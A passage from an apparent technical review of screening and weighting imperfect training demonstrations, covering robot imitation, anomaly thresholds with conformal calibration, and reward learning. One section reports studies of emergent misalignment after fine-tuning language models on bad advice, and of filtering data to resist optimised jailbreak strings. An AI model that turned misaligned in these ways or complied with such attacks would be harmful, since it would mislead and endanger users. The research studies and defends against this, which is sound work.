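On the same task, Chen and colleagues compared Demo-SCORE with other methods, using six different mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations. A policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 79.9% of the time on average. The best of the other methods, which added successful rollouts to the training data, raised this to 88.2%. Demo-SCORE raised it to 94.4%, or to 92.0% when its classifiers were trained on only 10 rollouts from each copy. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, Demo-SCORE raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points. It tended to discard demonstrations in which the arm reached for a strawberry from above or gripped a marker pen by the edge of its cap. A person would probably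 not have discarded these, because they had all succeeded.

Demo-SCORE can also discard a strategy because few demonstrations show it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that underrepresented strategies cause failures, as unreliable ones do, because a policy with too few examples of a strategy will sometimes attempt it and fail. Filtering may leave the policy with less coverage of unusual states, which they accept because their goal is reliability on one task. They therefore recommend the method for the final stage of training, not earlier stages, where variety helps.

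The argument is sound if the common strategy works wherever the rare one does. Suppose the policy uses a common strategy in 95% of rollouts, with 90% success, and a rare one in the other 5%, with 40% success, for an overall success rate of 87.5%. If the common strategy would work just as well in those 5%, dropping the rare one raises the total to 90%. But if the demonstrators used the rare strategy because nothing else works in that situation, success there falls to zero and the total drops to 85.5%. Recording more demonstrations of the rare strategy might fix the problem without losing anything. The tests measured average success over all trials, which could rise even if the policy got worse in an uncommon situation.

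The classifier can also learn the wrong cause of failure. When Agia and colleagues tried Demo-SCORE on the bookshelf task, failures occurred when a second book lay on top, and the classifier appears to have treated that book as the cause. Filtering then discards the demonstrations that show what to do with a second book. They could not use Demo-SCORE on the box task because every rollout failed, which left the classifier no successes to learn from. However, they used their own version of the method, with only 25 rollouts from a single copy of the policy, whereas Chen and colleagues used at least 100 on their real robot.

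### Attribution in language-model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong career advice, can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked which examples are responsible. They fine-tuned a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and estimated each one's influence on its answers to 44 test questions. Then they removed a fifth of the data in different ways and retrained, with 12 training runs for each:

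| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The 20% that a harmfulness classifier rated worst | no significant change |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores contain information that the harmfulness classifier misses, but the drop of 5 points is modest, partly because all the remaining examples were also bad advice. A random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, was enough to produce the full effect.

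A demonstration's influence also depends on the learner, much as its feasibility depends on the robot. On two of three datasets, influence scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, while scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering with another model's scores generally worked less well than filtering with the learner's own.

Measuring influence on one particular test answer tends to favour training examples with similar wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead measure influence on a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil". On four datasets that were half benign and half bad, filtering by this measure changed the trait more than filtering by ordinary influence functions did. A much simpler score, the overlap between an example's activations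 and the trait direction, was often competitive with ordinary influence functions and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds.

The largest test used an ordinary fine-tuning dataset with no planted faults. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored all 939,343 examples in a public dataset called Tulu 3 by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe responses, and removed the top 20%. They then fine-tuned small models and attacked them with optimised strings of text designed to make them comply with harmful requests. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

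| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Removed by a model that judged content | Removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |

Scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge mostly stayed about the same. A single small model computed all the gradients, so in this case the selection transferred to other models.

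The gradient filter removed some surprising examples. In one mathematics subset, it removed examples with failed Python code more often than others. It also removed about 40% of two subsets of safety training data, twice the overall rate, including a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. The content judge removed these subsets at similar rates. The model should learn such refusals, but they may score badly because they share a subject with the unsafe responses. The models still became harder to attack, but a filter that kept the refusals might have done better.

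### Harmless examples that cause harm

The methods described so far rank individual examples, assuming that some are worse than others. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found a kind of harm that doesn't fit this assumption well. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples of good advice about keeping and sharing research data, then asked about the private data of app users. Fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Training on examples about choosing animals by sex for breeding had a larger effect on questions about gender equality, where the rate rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

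Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. The training and test questions have similar internal representations in the model, so training that changes its answers to the training questions also changes its answers to the test questions. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The researchers had already used a judge model to remove the training examples it considered misaligned, generally under 1%. An influence score could do better than the judge only if its target measure included privacy questions, because the change hardly showed up on three general alignment tests. Even with the right target, deleting influential examples would remove good advice about research data.

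Adding data worked much better than removing it would have. Up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but 50 correct answers about user privacy returned the rate to its original level. Those 50 made up less than 5% of the training data, so a filter that discarded the rarest 5% could have removed the examples that kept the model safe.

A harmful effect that nobody can spot by reading single examples may still be predictable from the dataset as a whole. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested this on more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehaviour. In its system, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how often that kind of misbehaviour appeared after earlier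 fine-tuning runs and how prone the target model already is to it. Given one case where the misbehaviour increased and one where it didn't, the system ranked them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 48–65% for leading language models that answered the question directly.

The forecasts seemed better at predicting that a dataset would cause trouble than at identifying which examples to delete. When they were used to filter data, on 1,000 ordinary chat examples, the filtered data led to the least misalignment on multiple-choice tests for all four models, with one tie. In open-ended conversations the benefit was unclear, and results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random.

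### The price of a target measure

Computation is the least demanding requirement. Agia and colleagues estimate that scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much computation as training the policy. Reddy and colleagues processed their 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips by computing gradients for only the last four blocks of a small network. For a robot, the rollouts are usually more demanding, because a person has to reset the scene and judge the outcome. CUPID's rankings settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder one.

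Demo-SCORE sets its own cut-off, but CUPID and QoQ only rank the demonstrations, so the designer has to choose how many to remove. Both also treat each demonstration's effect as independent of the others. If only two drives show a rare manoeuvre, each may look dispensable because the other is there, and a filter that acts on both scores at once removes the manoeuvre from the dataset.

The target measure is harder to get right. Someone has to decide what counts as success, which demonstrations to trust or which answers are unsafe, and any mistake affects every score. If the measure is whether the car arrives undamaged, a car that rolls through an empty junction without stopping still counts as a success, and the demonstrations that encourage this behaviour gain credit.

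The scores also don't reliably measure a demonstration's effect in situations that the evaluation never reaches. If one drive in 50 involves an emergency, 25 rollouts have a 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, chance of including no emergencies, and 100 rollouts have a 13% chance. If the rollouts include none, the score of a swerve demonstration reflects only its effect on ordinary driving, which is likely to be slight and may be negative. In the box task, CUPID favoured the pick-up demonstrations because the rollouts used the box with the shifted weight. Rollouts with the original box, where sliding works, would have provided no such basis for favouring them.

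The designer can stage the missing situations. If the policy drives straight at a simulated child and fails, demonstrations that make driving straight less likely in that state gain credit, even if there are few of them. Staging 25 such rollouts produces as many emergencies as about 1,250 ordinary drives, but it covers only the emergencies that somebody thought to stage.

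## Where to set the threshold

An anomaly score or an influence score ranks demonstrations, but the designer still has to decide where to stop discarding. That decision depends on how harmful it would be to discard a good demonstration or keep a bad one, which is determined by the task and the dataset rather than the score.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a particular demonstration is faulty. Let L_d be the loss from discarding it if it is good, and L_k the loss from keeping it if it is faulty. Discarding has an expected loss of (1 − p)·L_d and keeping has an expected loss of p·L_k, so discarding is better when

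p > L_d / (L_d + L_k)

Suppose a drive shows lane keeping on a motorway, as do hundreds of others. Discarding it if it is sound does little harm, say a quarter as much as keeping it if it is faulty. The cut-off is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the designer should discard the drive if it has more than a 20% chance of being faulty, even if it is probably fine. If the drive is one of very few that show an emergency swerve, discarding a sound one might do four times as much harm as keeping a faulty one, and the cut-off rises to 4/5 = 0.8.

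In the running example of 1,000 drives, 50 are unusual and 30 of those are faulty, so p is 0.6 for each unusual drive if nothing else tells them apart. The rule discards all 50 if they are redundant and keeps them all if they are irreplaceable. Unusual demonstrations also tend to have few substitutes, so a high anomaly score often comes with both a higher p and a higher L_d. It is therefore risky to assume that the demonstrations with the highest scores are the safest to discard.

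Someone has to label a sample to estimate p, because an anomaly score is not a probability. If a person watches 20 drives with scores near a proposed threshold and 8 are faulty, p is about 0.4 there, give or take 0.1. The losses are harder to estimate, though the rule depends only on their ratio. Most methods in use don't account for the losses.

### Guessing the number of faults

One common method is to assume a contamination rate and flag that fraction of the data. At 3%, the software flags the 30 drives with the highest scores. If the 50 unusual drives all have similar scores, about 18 of those 30 are faulty and 12 are correct swerves, while another 12 faulty drives stay in the data. So even when the assumed rate is right, about 40% of the flagged drives can be good. The software would also flag 30 drives if none were faulty.

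A fixed top-k cut-off flags the same number of demonstrations whatever the size of the dataset, so k = 30 flags 3% of 1,000 drives but 0.3% of 10,000. It makes sense when k reflects a practical limit, such as the number of drives a person has time to watch.

### Tuning the cut-off

*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations through Dynamics Evaluation* (Bu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses a physical angle as its cut-off. People steered a simulated robot arm towards an object and grasped it. For each step of the approach, the method measures the angle between the gripper's movement and the straight line to the object. Steps whose angle exceeds a chosen "noise angle" count as noise, so a noise angle of 180° keeps every step.

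Bu and colleagues tested values of this angle from 10° to 180° on 90 demonstrations (30 good, 30 slow and 30 failed) and measured how often the trained policy succeeded. It succeeded most often with angles between 20° and 60°. Larger angles let in more noise, and smaller ones discarded useful steps. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to this choice.

Tuning on task performance comes close to applying the cost rule, because the success rate reflects both kinds of mistake. But it takes a lot of training and testing, since every candidate cut-off needs its own policy and enough rollouts to judge it. If the test contains few emergencies, the success rate, like other measures of average success, can also fail to show the harm from a cut-off that removes every swerve.

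The noise angle would penalise a gripper for swerving around an obstacle, because the gripper is then not heading for the object. Bu and colleagues leave the problem of telling such detours from noise to future work. They do make one exception by hand. Because the grasp is brief but essential, they keep every grasping step from successful demonstrations and give it extra weight. In terms of the cost rule, they treat L_d as high for those steps.

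### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the false alarm rate has a known upper bound, whatever the distribution of the scores. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, set out the argument, which for a false alarm rate α runs as follows:

1. Take N normal trajectories that played no part in building the score. Give each one a score and sort the scores.
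2. A new normal trajectory is equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 places in that order. Without ties, the probability that its score is no higher than the kth smallest is therefore k/(N + 1).
3. Choose the smallest k for which this probability is at least 1 − α, which is k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. Flag any trajectory that scores above the kth smallest.

With 50 normal trajectories and a 5% false alarm rate, (N + 1)(1 − α) is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. A new normal trajectory exceeds it with probability 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th would give 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the 5% limit.

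A finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% only if there are at least 19 trajectories. With exactly 19, the threshold is the largest score. With 18, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 scores, which doesn't exist, and even using the largest score would give a false alarm rate of 1/19, or 5.3%. A 1% guarantee requires at least 99 trajectories.

Experiments on real robots often have too few trajectories to guarantee a low false alarm rate. Xu and colleagues aimed for a rate (α) of 5% in their failure detection tests, but set the width of their thresholds from only 12 to 23 successful rollouts, and from fewer than 19 in five of the eight settings they list. With 12 rollouts, a threshold set at an observed score can guarantee a rate no lower than 1/13, or 7.7%. They found that changing α between 0.01 and 0.10 made little difference on the real robots,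 because with so few rollouts the threshold often stays at the same score.

Leaving out the "+ 1" matters at these sizes too. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses the plain quantile and says that the difference is "not negligible" with a few tens of calibration demonstrations. With 20, for example, the plain 95% quantile is the 19th score, which gives a false alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected rule picks the 20th score, which halves the rate.

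The designer still has to choose α. Rolland and colleagues propose two scores. One worked best with α between 0.05 and 0.15, and the other became competitive only between 0.85 and 0.99. Their main comparison averages over α values from 0.80 to 0.95, which would allow most normal trajectories to trigger an alarm at some point. They conclude that calibration is a design choice that researchers should report separately.

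The cost rule can guide that choice. At α = 5%, a detector may flag about 49 of the 970 legitimate drives. If it also catches 27 of the 30 faulty ones, about 36% of the flagged drives are faulty. On average, that is high enough to justify discarding flagged drives if they are redundant (a cut-off of 0.2) but not if they are irreplaceable (0.8). Drives just above the threshold are less likely to be faulty than the average flagged drive, so the case for discarding them is weaker. The 5% is also an average over all legitimate drives, and most of the false alarms may be rare drives.

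### Thresholds that change during a trajectory

Scores can rise and fall during a normal trajectory. If grasping an object always scores higher than moving towards it, a constant threshold high enough to accept normal grasps will miss faults during the approach.

Setting a separate 95% threshold for each step fixes this but gives up the guarantee for the trajectory as a whole. If the steps were independent, a normal trajectory of 100 steps would have only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of staying below all its thresholds. Real steps are far from independent, which reduces the problem in practice but doesn't eliminate it.

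Xu and colleagues use a method that keeps the guarantee:

1. Split the successful rollouts into two groups.
2. From one group, compute the mean score μ_t at each time t, and a scale s_t, which can be constant or can be larger where the scores vary more.
3. For each rollout in the other group, find the largest deviation from μ_t at any time, measured in units of s_t.
4. Take the conformal quantile h of these largest deviations. The threshold at time t is μ_t + h·s_t.

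If the approach has a mean score of 2 and a scale of 0.5, the grasp has a mean score of 6 and a scale of 1, and h is 3, then the thresholds are 3.5 for the approach and 9 for the grasp. A score of 5 therefore sets off an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp. The bound applies to whole rollouts because each rollout contributes a single number to the calibration.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared the options on three simulated and two real robot tasks:

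| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes passed | Bound for whole rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | Yes |
| Band around the mean | 72% | 84% | Yes |
| Separate quantile for each step | 91% | 65% | No |

The main results use the last option because it did best on a measure that also rewards early warnings. The two thresholds with a guarantee flagged 13–16% of successes, although they were set to allow only 1–10%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since many test rollouts involved changed objects or positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The real-robot experiments also had only 10 calibration rollouts, too few to guarantee any rate below 9.1%.

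All these figures come from a system that raises an alarm only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its policy's choice of action is also uncertain. When either signal alone could raise an alarm, the band caught 98% of failures but passed only 18% of successes. Requiring both signals reduced false alarms much more than switching between the two guaranteed thresholds did.

### When the guarantee fails

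The argument assumes that the calibration trajectories and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. Steps within a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each one resembles the step before. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) therefore smooth the scores and keep only the maximum from each trajectory, so that only whole trajectories have to be exchangeable. They warn that changes in the environment or the operator's behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift can break even this weaker assumption.

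One experiment tested several anomaly scores on a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. It used 7 normal trajectories for calibration and aimed to pass 85% of normal ones. The best score passed 88% of normal trajectories and caught 95% of failures. Two simpler scores passed only 65% and 67% of normal trajectories, and random scores passed 55%. The guarantee is supposed to hold for any score, even a random one, so a bad score can't explain the shortfall.

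Ward and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small sample, which can easily be unrepresentative. Part of it may come from the missing correction. The plain 85% quantile of seven scores lies close to the sixth-lowest, and a new trajectory's score falls below the sixth-lowest only 6/8, or 75%, of the time.

When conditions change, the designer can recalibrate the threshold. In the towel experiments of Xu and colleagues, thresholds set under familiar conditions flagged nearly every success under new ones. Thresholds set from successes under the new conditions worked better, but someone first has to collect and verify those successes.

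*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that faults in the calibration set usually make the detector flag too few trajectories. Suppose 3 of the 50 calibration trajectories are faulty and have the three highest scores. The threshold, the 49th smallest score, is then the middle of the three faulty scores. Hardly any normal trajectory will exceed it, but a new fault of the same kind has only a 50% chance of doing so.

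The effect can reverse if faults score lower than normal trajectories, as a smooth and confident mistake might. Let n₁ be the number of faults in the calibration set, n₀ the number of normal trajectories, and F the average share of those faults that score no higher than the threshold. Bashari and colleagues prove that

false alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − F)

If all 3 faults score below the threshold, F is 1 and the bound rises only from 5% to about 5.3%. A few faults in the calibration set therefore raise the false alarm rate only slightly, but they can greatly reduce the number of faults the detector catches.

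Deleting the highest calibration scores without checking that they are faults can raise the false alarm rate. If all 50 trajectories are normal and the designer deletes the top 3, the threshold becomes the 46th smallest of the remaining 47 scores. A new normal trajectory exceeds it with a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%, almost twice the intended rate. Bashari and colleagues recommend having a person label the highest scores, within a budget of perhaps 50 labels, and removing only the confirmed faults. Labelling also keeps rare legitimate behaviour in the calibration set, which raises the threshold and makes similar behaviour less likely to be flagged later.

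### From monitoring a robot to screening data

These robotics studies calibrate monitors, which watch a trained policy at work and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. The same rule can screen training data, but errors there have different consequences. A monitor's false alarm may stop the robot while somebody checks it. A false alarm in screening removes an example from training, and if no other demonstration shows the same manoeuvre, the policy may never learn it. A monitor that misses a failure may let the robot break something straight away, while the effect of a missed faulty demonstration is usually weakened by good ones. A threshold that suits a monitor will therefore often be too strict for screening.

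Screening human demonstrations also requires different calibration data from monitoring a policy. A designer can calibrate a monitor on the policy's own successful rollouts, but people and robots move differently, so screening requires manually checked demonstrations from the same people and tasks. This is largely circular, because the purpose of screening is to obtain clean demonstrations, but a clean sample is much easier to get than a clean dataset.

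The score must also treat the calibration set and the screened demonstrations alike. If its model trains on the demonstrations it will screen, they will seem less anomalous than the held-out calibration set, and the threshold will miss faults. One solution is to split the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others. Calibrating on the model's own training data causes the opposite problem, a threshold that is too low. Römer and colleagues did this to save rollouts. They say it breaks the strict guarantee but worked well in their tests.

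False alarms also add up when the designer screens a whole dataset. To expect fewer than one false alarm among 970 legitimate drives, the designer needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Setting a threshold for that rate takes at least 999 drives already checked to be normal, which is as much work as checking the dataset by hand.

Thresholds that vary with time are harder to apply to human demonstrations, because people work at different speeds. Bu and colleagues collected good demonstrations lasting 100–150 steps and slow ones lasting 200–400. At step 120, a fast demonstrator may be grasping the object while a slow one is still approaching it, so the designer would first have to align the demonstrations by stage. However, screening can use the whole trajectory, including how it ended, while a monitor has to decide before the end.

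A threshold can also bound missed faults instead of false alarms. Feldman and colleagues have a person stop the robot whenever it becomes unsafe, and calibrate on the states where that happened. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot comes close enough to a known unsafe state. They set that distance so that the monitor misses at most a chosen share of future errors on average. The same arithmetic applies, so a 5% miss rate needs at least 19 examples of errors. In a dataset where 3% of drives are faulty, someone would have to watch about 630 random drives to find 19 faults. The bound covers only errors like the ones already collected, and it does not limit false alarms.

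### How many wrong examples a language model tolerates

A designer who expects faults to do little harm can afford a higher threshold. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, measured the harm for GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples at a time, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were incorrect. The examples covered coding, finance, health and law, and the mistakes were either obvious or (except in coding) subtle. They repeated each run three times and had a language model grade the answers to about 100 new questions. With obvious mistakes in the training data, this many answers were poor or dangerous:

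| Incorrect examples | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of low proportions of incorrect data. They warn in their abstract that 10–25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance, but call the effect insignificant in their results section. The results section is right by the measure in the table.

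One sign of damage at low proportions of incorrect data is that excellent answers became rarer. In finance, the original model gave 89, while the model trained on 10% incorrect data gave 16. Most of the latter's other answers were merely good. But the study has no model fine-tuned on entirely correct data, so the drop could come from the style of the training answers rather than the mistakes.

The steep rise beyond 50% may be partly due to the sampling temperature, which was set to 0 in the tests. At that setting the models always chose their most probable next token, so a minority of mistakes could have no effect on their output, as in the earlier example of 97 right drivers and 3 wrong ones. Sampling at a higher temperature might have revealed more harm at 10% and 25%.

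The figures also don't separate L_k from L_d, because going from 10% to 25% incorrect replaced 900 correct examples with 900 wrong ones. Any harm therefore combines the loss of the good examples with the effect of the bad ones. The change was at most 2 answers in 100, which suggests both losses were small for these subjects, where thousands of correct examples remained. A rare topic with 10 correct examples could be much more sensitive.

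The researchers also tested for emergent misalignment. When 90% of the finance training data was incorrect, 22.5% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful if the mistakes were obvious and 38.9% if they were subtle. The rate was zero when 50% or less of the finance data was incorrect, and zero for coding at every level of incorrect data.

Those thresholds may not carry over to other models or tests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that measured rates of such misbehaviour depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring cut-offs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the misbehaviour consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The other data in the training mix also matter. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat data to bad advice reduced the misbehaviour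 slightly in some cases but did not remove it. Correct answers on the same subject, which Ouyang and colleagues used, may dilute mistakes better than unrelated data does.

### Hard cut-offs and graded weights

Instead of keeping or discarding a demonstration, the designer can give it a weight w between 0 and 1, but this doesn't help if both losses change in proportion to the weight. The expected loss is then (1 − w)(1 − p)·L_d + w·p·L_k, which is linear in w, so the best weight is always 0 or 1, and the cost rule determines which.

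Graded weights are better when the losses are curved, for example when a demonstration's first bit of weight preserves most of its value. If the losses grow with the square of the change in weight, the best choice is

w = (1 − p)·L_d / ((1 − p)·L_d + p·L_k)

With p = 0.6, this gives 0.14 for the redundant drive and 0.73 for the irreplaceable one.

Behaviour cloning gives an extreme case of such a curve. In a problem small enough to tabulate, a demonstration's weight matters only relative to the weights of other demonstrations in the same state. If only one drive reaches a state, the policy copies its action there whether the weight is 1 or 0.1, but loses the action at 0. A low weight can thus preserve a rare correct action that deletion would remove, but it can preserve a rare mistake in the same way.

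Bu and colleagues compared hard and graded versions of their noise angle. The graded weight falls smoothly from about 1 for a step straight towards the object to about 0 at the noise angle, passing 0.5 halfway. A third version also penalises the policy for imitating steps with low weights. With 30 demonstrations and a noise angle of 60°, the policies succeeded at these rates:

| Demonstrations | No filter | Hard cut-off | Graded weights | Graded weights and penalty |
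|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 66.9% | 86.4% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Slow | 38.1% | 51.5% | 61.8% | 71.9% |
| Half good, half slow | 27.7% | 51.4% | 82.2% | 91.9% |

Graded weights made no real difference for good demonstrations but helped a lot with the mixture. The comparison somewhat favours them, though, because with the noise angle at 60° they give steps above 30° less than half weight, while the hard cut-off keeps those steps at full weight. When Bu and colleagues set the noise angle to 30° on the full set of 90 demonstrations, the hard cut-off raised the success rate by 50 points and graded weights by 53. Much of the benefit of graded weights may therefore come from making a badly placed threshold less harmful.

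With the threshold at 30°, the penalty raised success by 60 points, but it depends more on a well-chosen threshold than graded weights alone do. At 10°, the method misclassifies some of the best steps as noise. The penalty then pushed the policy away from those steps, so graded weights without it did better.

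## Weighting demonstrations when a reward is learned from them

When a method learns a reward from the demonstrations, changing a demonstration's weight changes that reward. The weight usually comes from a confidence score r(x), the estimated probability that a state-action pair x comes from good behaviour.

### From a confidence score to a reward

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, assume that the demonstrations mix pairs from an optimal policy with pairs from worse ones. Let p(x) be how often x occurs in the demonstrations, and η the share of pairs that are good. By Bayes' rule, the good pairs on their own have the distribution

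p_good(x) = r(x)·p(x) / η

so giving each pair a weight of r(x)/η makes the mixed data stand in for clean data. Since η is the average of r, the average weight is 1. With η = 0.3, a pair with r = 0.9 gets a weight of 3, and a pair with r = 0.03 gets 0.1.

Their method, 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), puts this weight into the objective of GAIL, the standard form of adversarial imitation. The discriminator D tries to maximise

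E_learner[log D(x)] + E_demo[(r(x)/η) · log(1 − D(x))]

and the learner receives −log D(x) as its reward. To find the best discriminator, let q(x) be how often x occurs in the learner's rollouts. The pair x contributes q log D + (rp/η) log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives q/D = (rp/η)/(1 − D), and therefore

D(x) = q / (q + rp/η)

reward(x) = log(1 + rp/(ηq))

If every score equals η, this is the reward of plain GAIL, log(1 + p/q). The reward depends on the score only through the product rp, so a pair with a low score can still have a high reward if the demonstrators show it often enough.

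### Predicting the missing scores

Scoring every pair by hand would take too long, so people score a sample. Wu and colleagues suggest asking several people whether a pair is optimal and using the share who say yes, or asking one person for a rating between 0 and 1. A classifier then predicts the other scores. It outputs a number g(x), and 1/(1 + e^(−g)) is the predicted score. On the scored pairs, it minimises the average of

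r·ℓ(g) + (1 − r)·ℓ(−g), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

A pair with r = 0.8 therefore counts as 80% of a good example and 20% of a bad one.

To use the unscored pairs as well, Wu and colleagues subtract the average of β·ℓ(−g) over the scored pairs and add its average over the unscored ones. Both groups are random samples of the same data, so the two terms cancel on average, and including them makes the estimate less noisy. They set β to the fraction of pairs that are unscored, which is 0.8 if people score 20% of them.

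Liu and colleagues, who introduced PN-GAIL, found a flaw in this loss. For a scored pair, the total coefficient of ℓ(−g) is 1 − r − β, which in this setting is negative whenever r is above 0.2. Training can then keep lowering the loss by raising g on that pair, so predictions end up too high for scored pairs and too low for unscored ones. PN-GAIL adds a matching pair of terms in ℓ(g) to counteract this. Across six tasks, the average error of the predicted scores fell from 0.13–0.36 to 0.01–0.29.

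Any error in the predicted scores carries over into the reward. IC-GAIL, a second method from Wu and colleagues, avoids the prediction step. It estimates the bad part of the data from the scored pairs, weighted by 1 − r, and blends it with the learner's rollouts in the proportions 1 − η to η. The learner trains until this blend matches the full set of demonstrations. The blend and the demonstrations contain the same bad part, so they match only when the learner's rollouts match the good part. IC-GAIL learns more slowly than 2IWIL because the learner's rollouts are only part of the blend.

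Wu and colleagues tested both methods on five simulated robots. A third of the pairs came from an optimal policy and the rest from two half-trained ones. A simulated labeller scored 20% of all the pairs. Both methods beat plain GAIL by a large margin, except on a two-legged walker, where the gain was smaller.

### A poor action that is shown often

Liu and colleagues illustrate a weakness of 2IWIL with an example that has one state and two actions. The poor action has r = 0.2 and the good one has r = 0.8, but demonstrators take the poor one five times as often, so η = (5 × 0.2 + 0.8)/6 = 0.3.

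Suppose the learner currently takes each action half the time. Under 2IWIL, the rewards are

- poor action: log(1 + (0.2 × 5/6)/(0.3 × 0.5)) = log 2.11 ≈ 0.75
- good action: log(1 + (0.8 × 1/6)/(0.3 × 0.5)) = log 1.89 ≈ 0.64

The poor action earns more because its fivefold lead in frequency outweighs the good action's fourfold lead in score.

PN-GAIL treats the doubtful share of each demonstrated pair, 1 − r, as a negative example, alongside the learner's own pairs. Its discriminator maximises

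E_learner[log D] + E_demo[r · log(1 − D)] + E_demo[(1 − r) · log D]

For a single pair, log D now has the coefficient q + (1 − r)p, and log(1 − D) has the coefficient rp. The two add up to p + q, so

D(x) = (q + (1 − r)p) / (p + q)

reward(x) = log( (p + q) / (q + (1 − r)p) )

In the example, this gives

- poor action: log(1.333/1.167) ≈ 0.13
- good action: log(0.667/0.533) ≈ 0.22

The rewards are now in the right order. The frequency p appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so demonstrating a poor action more often can't raise its reward much. Even if the learner never takes an action, PN-GAIL's reward for it is at most −log(1 − r), which is 0.22 for the poor action and 1.61 for the good one. Under 2IWIL, the reward grows without limit as q approaches zero.

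These rewards change as the learner changes its behaviour, and training settles when both actions earn the same. With an ideal discriminator and no bonus for randomness, the learner would end up taking the poor action 83% of the time under plain GAIL, 56% under 2IWIL and 28% under PN-GAIL. In general, as long as no action's share reaches zero, PN-GAIL settles at

q = p_good + (1 − η)(p_good − p_bad)

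where p_bad is the distribution of the bad pairs. It overshoots the estimated good behaviour, in the direction away from the bad.

Whether 2IWIL's 56% is a mistake depends on what r means. If 0.2 is the probability that the pair came from the optimal policy, then by Bayes' rule the optimal policy takes this "poor" action 56% of the time, and 2IWIL copies it exactly. PN-GAIL would then be wrong. The example shows a fault in 2IWIL only if r is a rating of quality, which is probably what most people would give if asked to score an action from 0 to 1.

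PN-GAIL's advantage was clearest on a pendulum swing-up task, where the scores were actually quality ratings, computed by rescaling rewards. A half-trained policy supplied four fifths of the demonstrations. PN-GAIL learned a nearly optimal policy, while GAIL, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL failed. Liu and colleagues also tested five simulated robots, using the demonstrations and scores from 2IWIL's published code, and PN-GAIL again had the highest returns on every task. On a four-legged robot, its performance fell only slightly when they cut the scored share of the data from 20% to 1%. It also still did well on the pendulum when they added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 to the scores.

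### When a rare good action gets a low score

Random noise raises some scores and lowers others, so much of it averages out. A classifier that has never seen a scored example of an emergency swerve could make the same mistake on all of them. To see what that would do, take the two-action state again and suppose that the good action wrongly gets r = 0.1 instead of 0.8. The share of the time that the learner ends up taking the good action is then:

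| Method | Correct score (0.8) | Wrong score (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAIL | 17% | 17% |
| 2IWIL | 44% | 9% |
| PN-GAIL | 72% | 1.5% |

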